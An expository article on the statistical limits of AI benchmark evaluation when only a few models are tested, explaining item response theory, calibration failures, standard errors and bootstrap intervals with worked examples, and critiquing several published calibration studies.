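# Statistical limits of measuring AI systems when few models exist

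## What a small number of models limits, and what it does not

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers and outside testers use to measure AI systems. It usually gives one percentage per system. Researchers now also want to use the same answers to learn which questions are hard, which ones separate strong systems from weak ones, and whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Psychometrics, the science of measuring people with tests, has had methods for this for decades, but psychometricians developed them on hundreds or thousands of test-takers. The 2017 mathematics test for American eighth-graders that Xi and Mazzeo (2023) use in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates* had 177 questions and about 144,000 student records. Many AI evaluations cover only one or two dozen systems. In *Item Response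 Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyze 5,255 questions and 192 AI systems, to their knowledge the largest analysis of its kind on safety benchmarks.

Such small numbers ruin some conclusions and leave others untouched. Telling them apart takes a little notation.

### The response matrix

Every evaluation ends in a table. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, call it the response matrix: one row for each system that takes the test, one column for each item (a question or task), and the result in the cell where they meet. For tests of agents, a row is usually a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. "Model" here means whatever AI system occupies a row; a set of equations fitted to the results is a "statistical model". An invented matrix of 12 models and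 6 items, with 1 for a correct answer, might look like this:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
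| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Solved by* | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | |

The table has three sample sizes. N is the number of models (12), J is the number of items (6), and R is the number of times each model attempts each item (1). R matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run.

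Most real matrices have far more tasks than models. Truong and Koyejo list 14 models and 812 tasks for WebArena, a test of web navigation, and 134 models and 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software. Some matrices are also incomplete. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because the older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions.

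### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a property of the test-taker and properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch, or one-parameter, model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b are measured on the same scale, in logits (units of log-odds). The model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one logit higher, and an 88% chance when it is two logits higher.

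The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability around that point:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

One extra logit of ability raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88% when a = 2, but only to 62% when a = 0.5. A three-parameter version adds a floor c for lucky guesses, which is around 0.25 for a question with four options: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

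The choice of equation changes what a score means. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers is all we need from the data to estimate ability, so models 1 and 4, with five each, get the same estimate. Under the two-parameter model, their estimates can differ, since model 1 missed item F and model 4 missed item E, and those items may discriminate differently. This is one reason Jo and Wilson (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, insist that a benchmark score is an inference and never a direct reading of capability.

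Estimating a and b from the answers of a set of models is called calibration, and the invented matrix shows how it can fail. All 12 models solved item A, so its best-fitting difficulty goes to minus infinity. Item D perfectly separates the six strongest models from the six weakest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that in this case a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. Item C has the same success rate as D, but two of its answers are out of order, which with only 12 models is enough to make its discrimination estimate finite.

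### Five tools for describing uncertainty

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples. For the share p of correct answers on J independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/J). Model 1 answered 5 of 6 items correctly, so its score has a standard error of 15 percentage points. At the same accuracy on 600 items, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points.

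A 95% confidence interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model 1, this gives roughly 80% to 86% on 600 items and 54% to 113% on the actual six items. The upper limit of 113% is impossible, and it arises because the formula assumes a large sample.

Coverage is how often a method for computing intervals captures the true value over repeated samples. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but with few data its coverage may be far lower. Suppose 90% of a large population of models would solve an item, and a tester draws 12 of them at random. In 28% of such draws, all 12 succeed, so the standard error formula gives zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Across all draws, the nominal 95% interval has 71% coverage.

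The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement many times and recomputing the result each time. The analyst can redraw rows to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of models, or columns to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and keeps it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. Having few rows limits the bootstrap more seriously. About 35% of redraws from the invented matrix leave out model 4, the only one that solved item F, so F looks unsolvable in those redraws. All 12 models solved item A, so every redraw gives 12 out of 12 and the item's bootstrap error is zero.

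Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst finds plausible before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. If every success rate for item A is equally plausible at the start, 12 successes in 12 give a posterior mean of 93%, with 95% of the probability between 75% and almost 100%. This is far more sensible than a single point, but it depends partly on the prior. A prior centred on one half (a beta distribution with both parameters at 4) gives a mean of 80% instead. With 1,200 successes in 1,200, the two priors give means of 99.9% and 99.7%.

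Priors can help a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves, calibrated the items on each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. With priors on the item parameters, they kept 68%.

### Which sample size limits which claim

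| Claim | What limits it | What adding the rest does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one model | J and R | More models: nothing |
| Gap between two named models | J and R | More models: more pairs to correct for |
| Difficulty or discrimination of an item | N | More runs: some help, up to a ceiling |
| Correlation between benchmarks, factor structure | N | More items and runs: less noise in each model's score |
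| Trend across models | N | More items and runs: less noise in each point |

Miller divides the variance of one model's average score into two parts. In the notation used here, with J items and R runs per item, the variance is (V_items + V_runs/R)/J, where V_items measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and V_runs is the average variance between runs on the same item. It does not depend on N, the number of models. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_items is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. With 100 items, the standard error is then 5.0 points for one run per item, 3.5 for four and 2.9 for an unlimited number, after which only adding items can reduce it.

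This also applies to the gap between two named models, which can be estimated more precisely if both take the same test. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so averaging the item-by-item differences cancels much of the shared variation. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the estimated gap.

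Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared only six models this way, on 1,497 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Having only six models does not make those comparisons unsound. However, six models form 15 pairs, and each pair tested adds another opportunity for a false positive. Five pairs differed at the usual 5% level, and three still did after a correction for the number of tests. Twelve models would form 66 pairs, so adding models makes this problem worse.

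The number of models limits how precisely item properties can be estimated. An item's success rate across N models, with R runs each, has variance (V_models + V_runs/R)/N, where V_models measures how much the chance of solving the item varies across models. With the same even spread and 12 models, the standard error is 14.4 points for one run each, and more runs cannot bring it below 8.3. Adding items changes neither figure. Calibration errors shrink roughly as 1/√N and can be much worse than that when N is very small.

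Running the same model again does not add a test-taker. The mistake is easy to make because software will accept the extra rows. Treating ten runs of each of the 12 models as 120 test-takers would give a standard error of 4.6 points on that item, when the correct one is 9.1. Miller warns against the same error with questions, where repeated answers to one question are counted as separate questions. A closely related model, such as another version of the same base model, adds some information, but less than a new test-taker would.

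A correlation between benchmarks has one data point per model, no matter how many test items each score is based on. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a textbook 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could plausibly be almost zero or very strong. With 134 models, the number in the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the interval would be 0.48 to 0.70.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between many scores to look for a few underlying abilities behind them. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites a factor analysis that found three abilities behind the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Those tasks form 351 pairs, and the correlation for each pair is computed from 29 points, one for each model. A trend line of scores against release dates also has one point for each model.

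### The whole group, or a sample from something larger

All these errors "from the choice of models" depend on the assumption that other models could have been in the table. An analyst can instead treat the models at hand as the whole group of interest. Item C's success rate of 6 out of 12 then describes only those 12 models, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the runs. Mandujano Reyes takes this view explicitly, treating models as fixed effects (separate unknowns, with no assumption about where they came from) and questions as random effects (draws from a larger pool). This seems right for a leaderboard of named products. It is much less useful for predicting how hard an item will be for next year's models, which is normally the reason for calibrating the item.

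The alternative is to treat the models as a sample. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how performance differs between languages, covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, and uses random effects for the model-language and model-benchmark combinations. It does so because hundreds of separate terms would overfit, while random effects pull the poorly supported ones towards zero. That is a good reason even for someone who doesn't believe in a population of models. But the spread between models still has to be estimated from only seven, and a standard deviation estimated from seven normally distributed values is typically off by almost 30%.

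It is unclear whether a wider population of models exists, and there is no list from which to draw a random sample, as a testing agency can do with American eighth-graders. Public tables partly reflect which models their makers chose to show. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites work by Singh and others, who found that selective reporting of commercial models had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Kearns also finds that size dominates the differences between models, so strongly that the "abilities" a factor analysis extracts can become proxies for parameter count. A different mix of large and small models might therefore produce different abilities.

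The population of models also changes over time. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call it a "very volatile" reference point because of the pace of progress, and propose measuring difficulty against the human population instead.

Miller's population of questions is arguably as imaginary as a population of models, since Miller describes it as hypothetical and unseen. But whoever wrote 500 questions can usually write 50 more in the same manner and check whether the results hold, while nobody can obtain another twelve frontier models from the same period.

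Under the Rasch model, a comparison between two items does not depend on which test-takers answered them. Truong and Koyejo stress that this holds only if the data fit the model's equation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the model's central requirement, that all items discriminate equally, and rejected it on all eight of their benchmarks. Where the requirement does hold, the Rasch model removes the bias from an unrepresentative selection of AI models, but not the noise from having few of them.

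An interval computed over models describes how much a result might change if the next models resembled the present ones in size, origin and date. Frontier models often won't, so the interval is best treated as conditional on that resemblance.

### What human testing recommends

*Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives the standard advice on sample size for the Rasch model. About 30 people are enough to estimate an item's difficulty to within one logit at 95% confidence, 100 to within half a logit, and 250 for high-stakes use. These figures are based on a standard error between 2/√N and 3/√N logits for N people, which is lowest when the items suit the test-takers' level. With 12 models, the 95% interval is ±1.1 logits at best and ±1.7 at worst. Even in the best case, if a model appears to have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, its true chance could be anywhere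 from 24% to 76%. Linacre also recommends at least eight correct and eight incorrect answers per item, which 12 models cannot supply.

A British questionnaire study, *The Measurement Properties and Acceptability of a New Parent–Infant Bonding Tool*, reports that some authorities want around 200 respondents for a Rasch analysis, while others accept 30.

Two-parameter calibration needs more respondents. There is no fixed standard, but *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* gives a suggested minimum of 250 to 500. For three parameters, Xi and Mazzeo cite a common guideline of 1,000 people per item, and the American national assessment normally calls for 2,000. Even with that many, the assessment's software puts priors on all three item parameters. Schroeders and Gnambs (2025), in *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, recommend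 simulating the planned study instead of relying on a general figure.

The precision a calibration needs depends on its purpose. Xi and Mazzeo simulated samples of 500 or more students per item and found that errors in the item parameters added only modestly to the uncertainty of group averages. Linacre cites older work in which random errors of up to half a logit in the item calibrations hardly biased the test-takers' measures. Rough calibration may therefore be enough for scoring models on a long test but far too rough to support a claim about any single item.

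By these standards, SWE-bench Verified's 134 rows are enough for a Rasch calibration but only about half the minimum for a two-parameter one. WebArena has 14 rows, fewer than the 16 that Linacre gives as the minimum for one-logit precision even when items are perfectly matched to the test-takers.

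## Simulation studies of question calibration with few models

Researchers can't check a calibration of real benchmark questions against the true difficulties, because nobody knows them. In a simulation, they choose the difficulties themselves, generate answers from them and see how closely the fitted values match the chosen ones. A hand calculation gives a fair idea of what to expect.

### One item and 12 models

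Suppose each of N models has a 75% chance of solving an item, and an analyst already knows their abilities. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of the item's difficulty is then

SE(b) = 1 / √(N × 0.75 × 0.25)

The standard error is 0.67 logits for 12 models and 0.07 for 1,000, so the 95% intervals are ±1.31 and ±0.14 logits. For an estimated success rate of 75%, the interval runs from 45% to 92% with 12 models and from 72% to 78% with 1,000.

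Discrimination is harder to estimate precisely. The last column below gives its standard error for an item of medium difficulty with a true discrimination of 1, when the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

| Models | SE of difficulty | Range around an estimated 75% success rate | SE of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.67 | 45% to 92% | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 55% to 88% | 0.53 |
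| 100 | 0.23 | 66% to 83% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 72% to 78% | 0.08 |

With 12 models, the 95% interval for an item's discrimination runs from −0.5 to 2.5. A value of −0.5 means that stronger models do worse on the item than weaker ones, and 2.5 means that the item separates them very sharply.

Assuming that abilities are known adds fairly little error here, because 500 items determine a model's ability to within about 0.1 logits. The equation's assumption that two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly causes more error. In practice, the question may have been in only one model's training data. This adds error to real calibrations that more runs do not remove.

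It also matters which 12 models take the test. *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* cites a result by Abdelbasit and Plackett that the best design for a single item under the two-parameter model puts half the test-takers at ability b + 1.543/a and half at b − 1.543/a, where their chances of success are 82% and 18%. With 12 models placed this way, the standard error of a discrimination of 1 would be 0.49, compared with 1.19 if six models were half a logit above the item's difficulty and six were half a logit below. A dozen frontier models released within the same few months would probably be more like the second group.

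### Estimates that run off to infinity

These standard errors presuppose that an estimate exists. With few models it often doesn't.

When all 12 models solve an item, like item A in the invented matrix, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its difficulty is minus infinity. If the models are equally able and the item's difficulty gives each a 90% chance of success, the probability of 12 successes is 0.28. This rises to 0.89 if each has a 99% chance and 0.99 if each has a 99.9% chance, and it keeps rising as the difficulty falls. The improvements soon become tiny, so the software stops and reports a large negative number that depends more on its tolerance setting than on the item.

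The next table gives the chance that every model solves an item, for different true success rates.

| True success rate | 12 models | 50 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 28% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 54% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 89% | 61% | 37% | under 0.1% |

In a benchmark of 500 items with true success rates of 90%, about 141 would have no finite difficulty estimate after a test of 12 models. The same would be true of hard items with success rates of 10%. If each model has a 5% chance of solving an item, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 will solve it, in which case its difficulty estimate goes to plus infinity.

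The estimate of an item's discrimination grows without limit when the item splits the models perfectly by ability, as item D did in the same matrix. Suppose six models have abilities half a logit above an item's difficulty and all solve it, while six have abilities half a logit below and all fail. The probability of this pattern is 0.003 with a discrimination of 1, 0.02 with 2, 0.39 with 5, and 0.92 with 10.

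With 12 models, normally distributed abilities and an item of medium difficulty, a perfect split occurs about 4% of the time if the item's true discrimination is 1, and about 15% of the time if it is 2. Items that discriminate well are therefore the most likely to get an absurd discrimination estimate. With 100 models, the chance of a perfect split is negligible.

A flat curve causes a different problem, which a large sample doesn't fix. Software often fits the two-parameter model as a slope and an intercept, then calculates difficulty by dividing the intercept by the slope. The result becomes unstable as the slope approaches zero. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using records from 6,544 model entries. They found 3,697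 items with an estimated discrimination of exactly zero, so the difficulty of those items is undefined. Their method does not allow negative discriminations, so a question that stronger models miss more often than weaker ones can also end up at zero.

Analysts can drop the affected items, put a prior on the item parameters, or cap the discrimination, as one analysis of the question set Humanity's Last Exam did with 29 models. Dropping items removes the easiest, the hardest and some of the most discriminating ones, so the remaining items no longer represent the benchmark.

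### Four ways to fit the same equations

The simplest approach, joint maximum likelihood, searches for the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed answers most probable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), which calibrates the same 14,042 questions on 1,000 models, rejects it because of the "incidental parameters problem" that Neyman and Scott described in 1948. Each new test-taker adds another ability to estimate, so the item estimates stay biased however many test-takers there are. Small AI evaluations have the reverse problem. Each new item adds parameters that must be estimated from only a dozen answers, so adding items does not remove the bias from the ability estimates.

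Researchers have four main alternatives:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a normal one, and estimates only the item parameters directly. Abilities come afterwards.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of samples from the Bayesian posterior. It is slow, but the samples describe the uncertainty in every parameter.
- Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It is much faster and only approximate.
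- The neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator belongs to Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. One network converts each model into an ability, a second converts each item into its parameters, and an IRT formula combines the two into a chance of success.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared all four estimators. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, for a total of 18,000 conditions. For each estimator, they examined whether the computation was feasible and how well it recovered the ranking of the language models, their predicted performance and the items' characteristics.

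The classical estimators could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could handle the size, but their item parameters and rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. AI evaluations tend to have few models and very many questions, so analysts may face both problems.

Ability in a large sample of schoolchildren may come close to a normal curve, whereas a set of AI models may contain a cluster of frontier systems, a cluster of small open ones and little in between. Data from 12 models are too limited to show which shape is right, so the software's assumption about the ability distribution goes largely unchecked.

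Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found both convergence failures and inaccurate estimates with much larger sets of models. They fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks, each with results from 2,211 models. The R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, converged on the two smallest benchmarks (541 and 756 items) but not on the other four (1,192 to 12,032 items). Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data and note that near-constant responses, such as those to extremely difficult items, cause problems for this kind of algorithm. They left the Python package py-irt, which uses variational inference, out of the real applications because it was much less accurate than its competitors in their simulations. Their own algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative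 on the six benchmarks.

The default simulation in that study had 1,000 models and 1,000 items, so a small sample can't explain py-irt's inaccuracy. The result also doesn't show that variational inference is inaccurate in general. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* also uses a variational method, and its difficulty estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992. But this correlation would not reveal a bias that the method introduces into both sets of estimates.

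### How fast the error falls

Takayama and Shimizu isolated the effect of the number of models in simulations by varying it from 25 to 1,000 while holding the number of items at 100. They generated 100 datasets for each condition. They drew abilities from a standard normal distribution and spread difficulties evenly between −2 and 2. Every model attempted every item five times.

The standard errors of the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, so halving them took four times as many models, though this curve was fitted only to the results for 100 models or more. Standard errors from a formula and from a bootstrap over models were both close to the actual spread of the estimates across simulated datasets. This is encouraging for the bootstrap, but the simulated conditions were favorable. The answers followed the two-parameter equation exactly, so models had no item-specific strengths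 or gaps, and five attempts by one model gave roughly as much information as single attempts by five equally able models. Errors should be larger in real evaluations with 25 models.

Takayama and Shimizu also tested a way to get more information from each model. Some systems expose the probability they assign to the correct option on a multiple-choice question, which is more informative than a right-or-wrong score. When the researchers started with 100 models scored as right or wrong, adding 50 models with probability scores made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models did.

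The reverse experiment started with 100 probability-scored models and added models scored as right or wrong. The item estimates at first got worse, because the method gives every observation equal weight, however noisy it is.

A rough calculation reproduces both findings. In the simulation, a probability score had about a twentieth of the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. Call the variances 0.05 and 1. With equal weights, the squared error is proportional to the sum of the variances divided by the square of the number of models:

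| Models in the calibration | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| 200 right-or-wrong | 200/200² = 0.0050 |
| 100 right-or-wrong, 50 probability | 102.5/150² = 0.0046 |
| 100 probability | 5/100² = 0.0005 |
| 100 probability, 90 right-or-wrong | 95/190² = 0.0026 |
| 100 probability, 1,000 right-or-wrong | 1,005/1,100² = 0.0008 |

Weights that reflected the noise would avoid the damage, and Takayama and Shimizu suggest them as future work. The size of the benefit depends heavily on that factor of twenty, which they chose guided partly by earlier measurements of how much token probabilities fluctuate between identical queries. Those measurements don't capture a model's quirks on particular items, which could make real probability scores much noisier as evidence about difficulty. Many commercial systems don't expose these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single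 next-token probability to use. Other work also uses the particular wrong option that a model chose.

### What happens with 40 students

Simulations of human testing go a little closer to the sizes common in AI. *Estimability before accuracy*, a study of classroom-scale tests, generated data for 40 to 200 students from items whose discriminations went no higher than about 2. These are its results for complete data:

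| Students | Simulated datasets with a usable solution | Average of the largest discrimination | Typical error in discrimination | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | 5.77 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 225 | 5.32 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 292 | 3.45 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 299 | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

With 40 students, the fit failed to give a usable solution far more often than with 200. When it succeeded, the largest estimated discrimination averaged almost three times the highest true value. The errors also grew faster than the 1/√N rule predicts. Going from 200 students to 40 should multiply the error in discrimination by √5, to 0.80, but it reached 1.29. That figure excludes the datasets with no usable solution, which were presumably the hardest to fit.

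Missing answers made the problem worse. When the study deleted some responses and fitted the rest directly, only 64 of the datasets with 40 students gave a usable solution. When it filled the gaps by multiple imputation, only 12 did so. LiveCodeBench and other benchmarks with incomplete response matrices may face a similar difficulty.

*Expectation-Maximization-Maximization*, a simulation of the three-parameter model, describes 1,000 examinees as a "moderately small" sample, which gives a sense of the sample sizes psychometricians normally use. Some have worked with much smaller samples. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) studies a Bayesian calibration method that estimates how much items vary overall and uses this to stabilize the estimate for each item.

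### A real calibration with 11 models

Embodied-BenchForge is a system of AI agents that builds benchmarks for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to produce six sets of 10,000 questions about what these machines see, then calibrated all 60,000 questions on the answers of 11 models.

They fitted a two-parameter IRT model with penalties on the parameters to prevent extreme estimates. They did not report difficulty estimates for items whose discrimination was within 0.05 of zero. They ran the IRT analysis last, after other checks on whether the questions were valid, and it did not affect the benchmark scores. They used it to count the items with a discrimination of at least 0.7, which they called highly discriminative, and to flag for review items that stronger models seemed to get wrong more often.

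Flagging questions for review is a modest use of IRT, and much easier to justify than publishing difficulty estimates. Still, 11 right-or-wrong answers give little information about any one question. By a rough calculation that ignores the penalty, a question with no discrimination would pass the 0.7 threshold about one time in eight. A question with a true discrimination of 0.7 would get a negative estimate, and so be flagged, about one time in six.

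To check stability, the researchers resampled the 11 models with replacement 1,000 times, each time refitting the abilities and item parameters and recording the share of highly discriminative items. The pooled share was 42.5% (95% interval 31.3% to 43.7%), and the share for the drone benchmark was 48.8% (interval 28.7% to 52.7%). According to the results table's caption, some entries are estimates the authors have not yet verified.

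Redrawing whole models and refitting everything is the right way to measure how much the result depends on the panel. In most of the intervals, though, the estimate is close to the upper end, probably because 11 draws with replacement contain only about seven different models on average. With so few models, more items have the same outcome for every model, and the penalty then keeps the discrimination of those items near zero. The intervals in effect reflect a smaller panel than the one the researchers used. The bootstrap also treats the 11 models as independent, although ten of them come from three developers (three GPT models, three Claude models and four Qwen models).

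The interval covers the share of highly discriminative items, which can hold steady even if different items qualify in each redraw. As a second check, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared each item's discrimination with a simpler measure, the average score of the top three models minus that of the bottom three. The two rankings of items had correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. But both measures come from the same 11 answers, so a chance pattern in those answers would raise both.

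The researchers also used the share of highly discriminative items to judge their own system. On the drone benchmark, this share fell from 49.4% to 36.7% when they removed the IRT step from benchmark construction. The bootstrap interval for that benchmark contains both numbers. Because the same models answered both sets of questions, the difference may vary less than either share, but showing this would require bootstrapping the difference itself.

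### Twelve models, and a stability test that is hard to fail

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, conclude more confidently that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and each attempted every item between 4 and 32 times. They then fitted a Rasch model by MCMC on 21 benchmarks, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions.

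The sampling showed no sign of failing to converge, but it could have converged just as well with a misleading selection of 12 models. To test the panel, Sun and colleagues removed one model at a time, refitted with the other 11, and correlated the new difficulties with the originals. The average correlation was at least 0.972 on every benchmark, and the lowest for any single refit was 0.914.

These correlations are high partly because all 11 models in each refit were also part of the original fit. If all the items were equally hard and their success rates differed only by luck, the success rates over 12 models and over 11 of the same models would still correlate at √(11/12), or about 0.957. That is the baseline for judging the results, and the lowest average, 0.972 for a set of logic puzzles with five objects, is only slightly above it. If the luck is independent from model to model, an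 average of 0.972 implies that only about 40% of the variation in estimated difficulty reflects real differences between items. The average of 0.995 for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 implies about 90%. This calculation is crude, since IRT difficulties are not plain success rates, but it suggests that 12 models may be adequate for some of these benchmarks and clearly inadequate for others.

Sun and colleagues also need precise difficulty estimates for single items. They rescale the difficulties so that the easiest item sits at 0 and the hardest at 1, then look for gaps, or stretches of the scale with no items. The width of a gap depends on the two items at its edges, and the whole scale depends on the easiest and hardest items. Nearly every model solves the easiest item and fails the hardest, so results from 12 models provide the least information about these two difficulties, and the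 estimates depend most heavily on the prior.

They also report that the Rasch model scored better than the two-parameter model on the BIC, a standard criterion for comparing statistical models, for 21 of their 25 benchmarks. This seems to conflict with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. But the BIC penalizes extra parameters, and a dozen AI models may provide too little evidence of unequal discrimination to outweigh that penalty.

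A tougher test compares question difficulties estimated from two groups with no models in common. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared two such groups of 500 and found a correlation of 0.992, which also gives a rough idea of what 12 models would achieve. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ratio r/(1 − r) grows in proportion to the number of models in each group. The ratio is about 126 for 500 models and therefore about 3 for 12, so difficulties from two separate groups of 12 would correlate at about 0.75. That would be enough to sort questions into easy, medium and hard, with a fair number of mistakes.

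Even 0.75 may be too optimistic for a panel of frontier systems. The 1,000 models ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. They covered only 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contained models closely related to those in the other.

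## The Open LLM Leaderboard and its thousands of related models

Benchmarks that many people have run seem to have no shortage of models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard and published each model's result on every question. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) collected over 152 million answers from these records, given by 6,875 models submitted by 1,355 users. That seems to be more than enough models even for the three-parameter model, for which a common guideline in human testing is 1,000 people per item.

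We can learn less from these records than we might expect from the number of rows. Many of the models are closely related, and most are much weaker than the models developers now want to measure.

### Short tests built from the records

Researchers have mainly used the leaderboard to shorten benchmarks. They calibrate the questions on models that have already answered all of them, choose a small subset, and predict a new model's full score from its answers to that subset.

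In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the two-parameter model that gives each AI model several abilities instead of one and describes each question by up to 16 numbers. They grouped questions with similar numbers into 100 clusters and kept the question nearest the center of each. A new model answers those 100 questions, and the fitted equation uses the resulting estimate of its abilities to predict its results on the rest of the benchmark. On MMLU, the average error in the estimated score was under 2 percentage points.

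*tinyBenchmarks* used 395 models, which Kipnis and colleagues argue is far too few to estimate so many parameters. They fitted a single ability per benchmark. They first removed questions that nearly every model solved or that had no relation to the total score. From each benchmark they drew 10,000 random subsets, kept a good one of 350 questions, calibrated it, and selected the most informative questions across the range of ability. This reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to 858.

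*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, an adaptive test that gives different models different questions. It starts with a question of medium difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five that would be most informative at that ability. The test stops when the standard error of this estimate reaches a preset level, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

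| | Models used for calibration | Questions available | Questions a new model answers | Reported error in the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 395 | about 14,000 (MMLU) | 100 per benchmark | about 2 points |
| *metabench* | most of 6,875 | 28,632 in six benchmarks | 858 in total | 1.24 points per benchmark, 0.58 for the overall average |
| ATLAS | 3,467 to 4,680 per benchmark | 627 to 5,600 per benchmark | 41 to 70 on average | 2.0 to 4.8 points |

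The ATLAS figures for questions answered and errors cover three of its five benchmarks at the strictest stopping level. The *metabench* errors are root mean squares, which give large misses more weight, while the others are average absolute errors. The comparison also depends on the scoring method. Li and colleagues applied their own to the two published *metabench* question sets for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and got errors of 5.0 and 11.5 points.

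The percentage correct on randomly chosen questions is a useful baseline for all of these methods. With 70 questions, its expected error is at most 4.8 points, whatever the model's accuracy. ATLAS used 70 questions on average for WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and its error was also 4.8 points. By this measure, calibrating on 4,680 models did not improve on random sampling for that benchmark. The calibration helped a lot on HellaSwag, where the error was 2.0 points with 41 questions.

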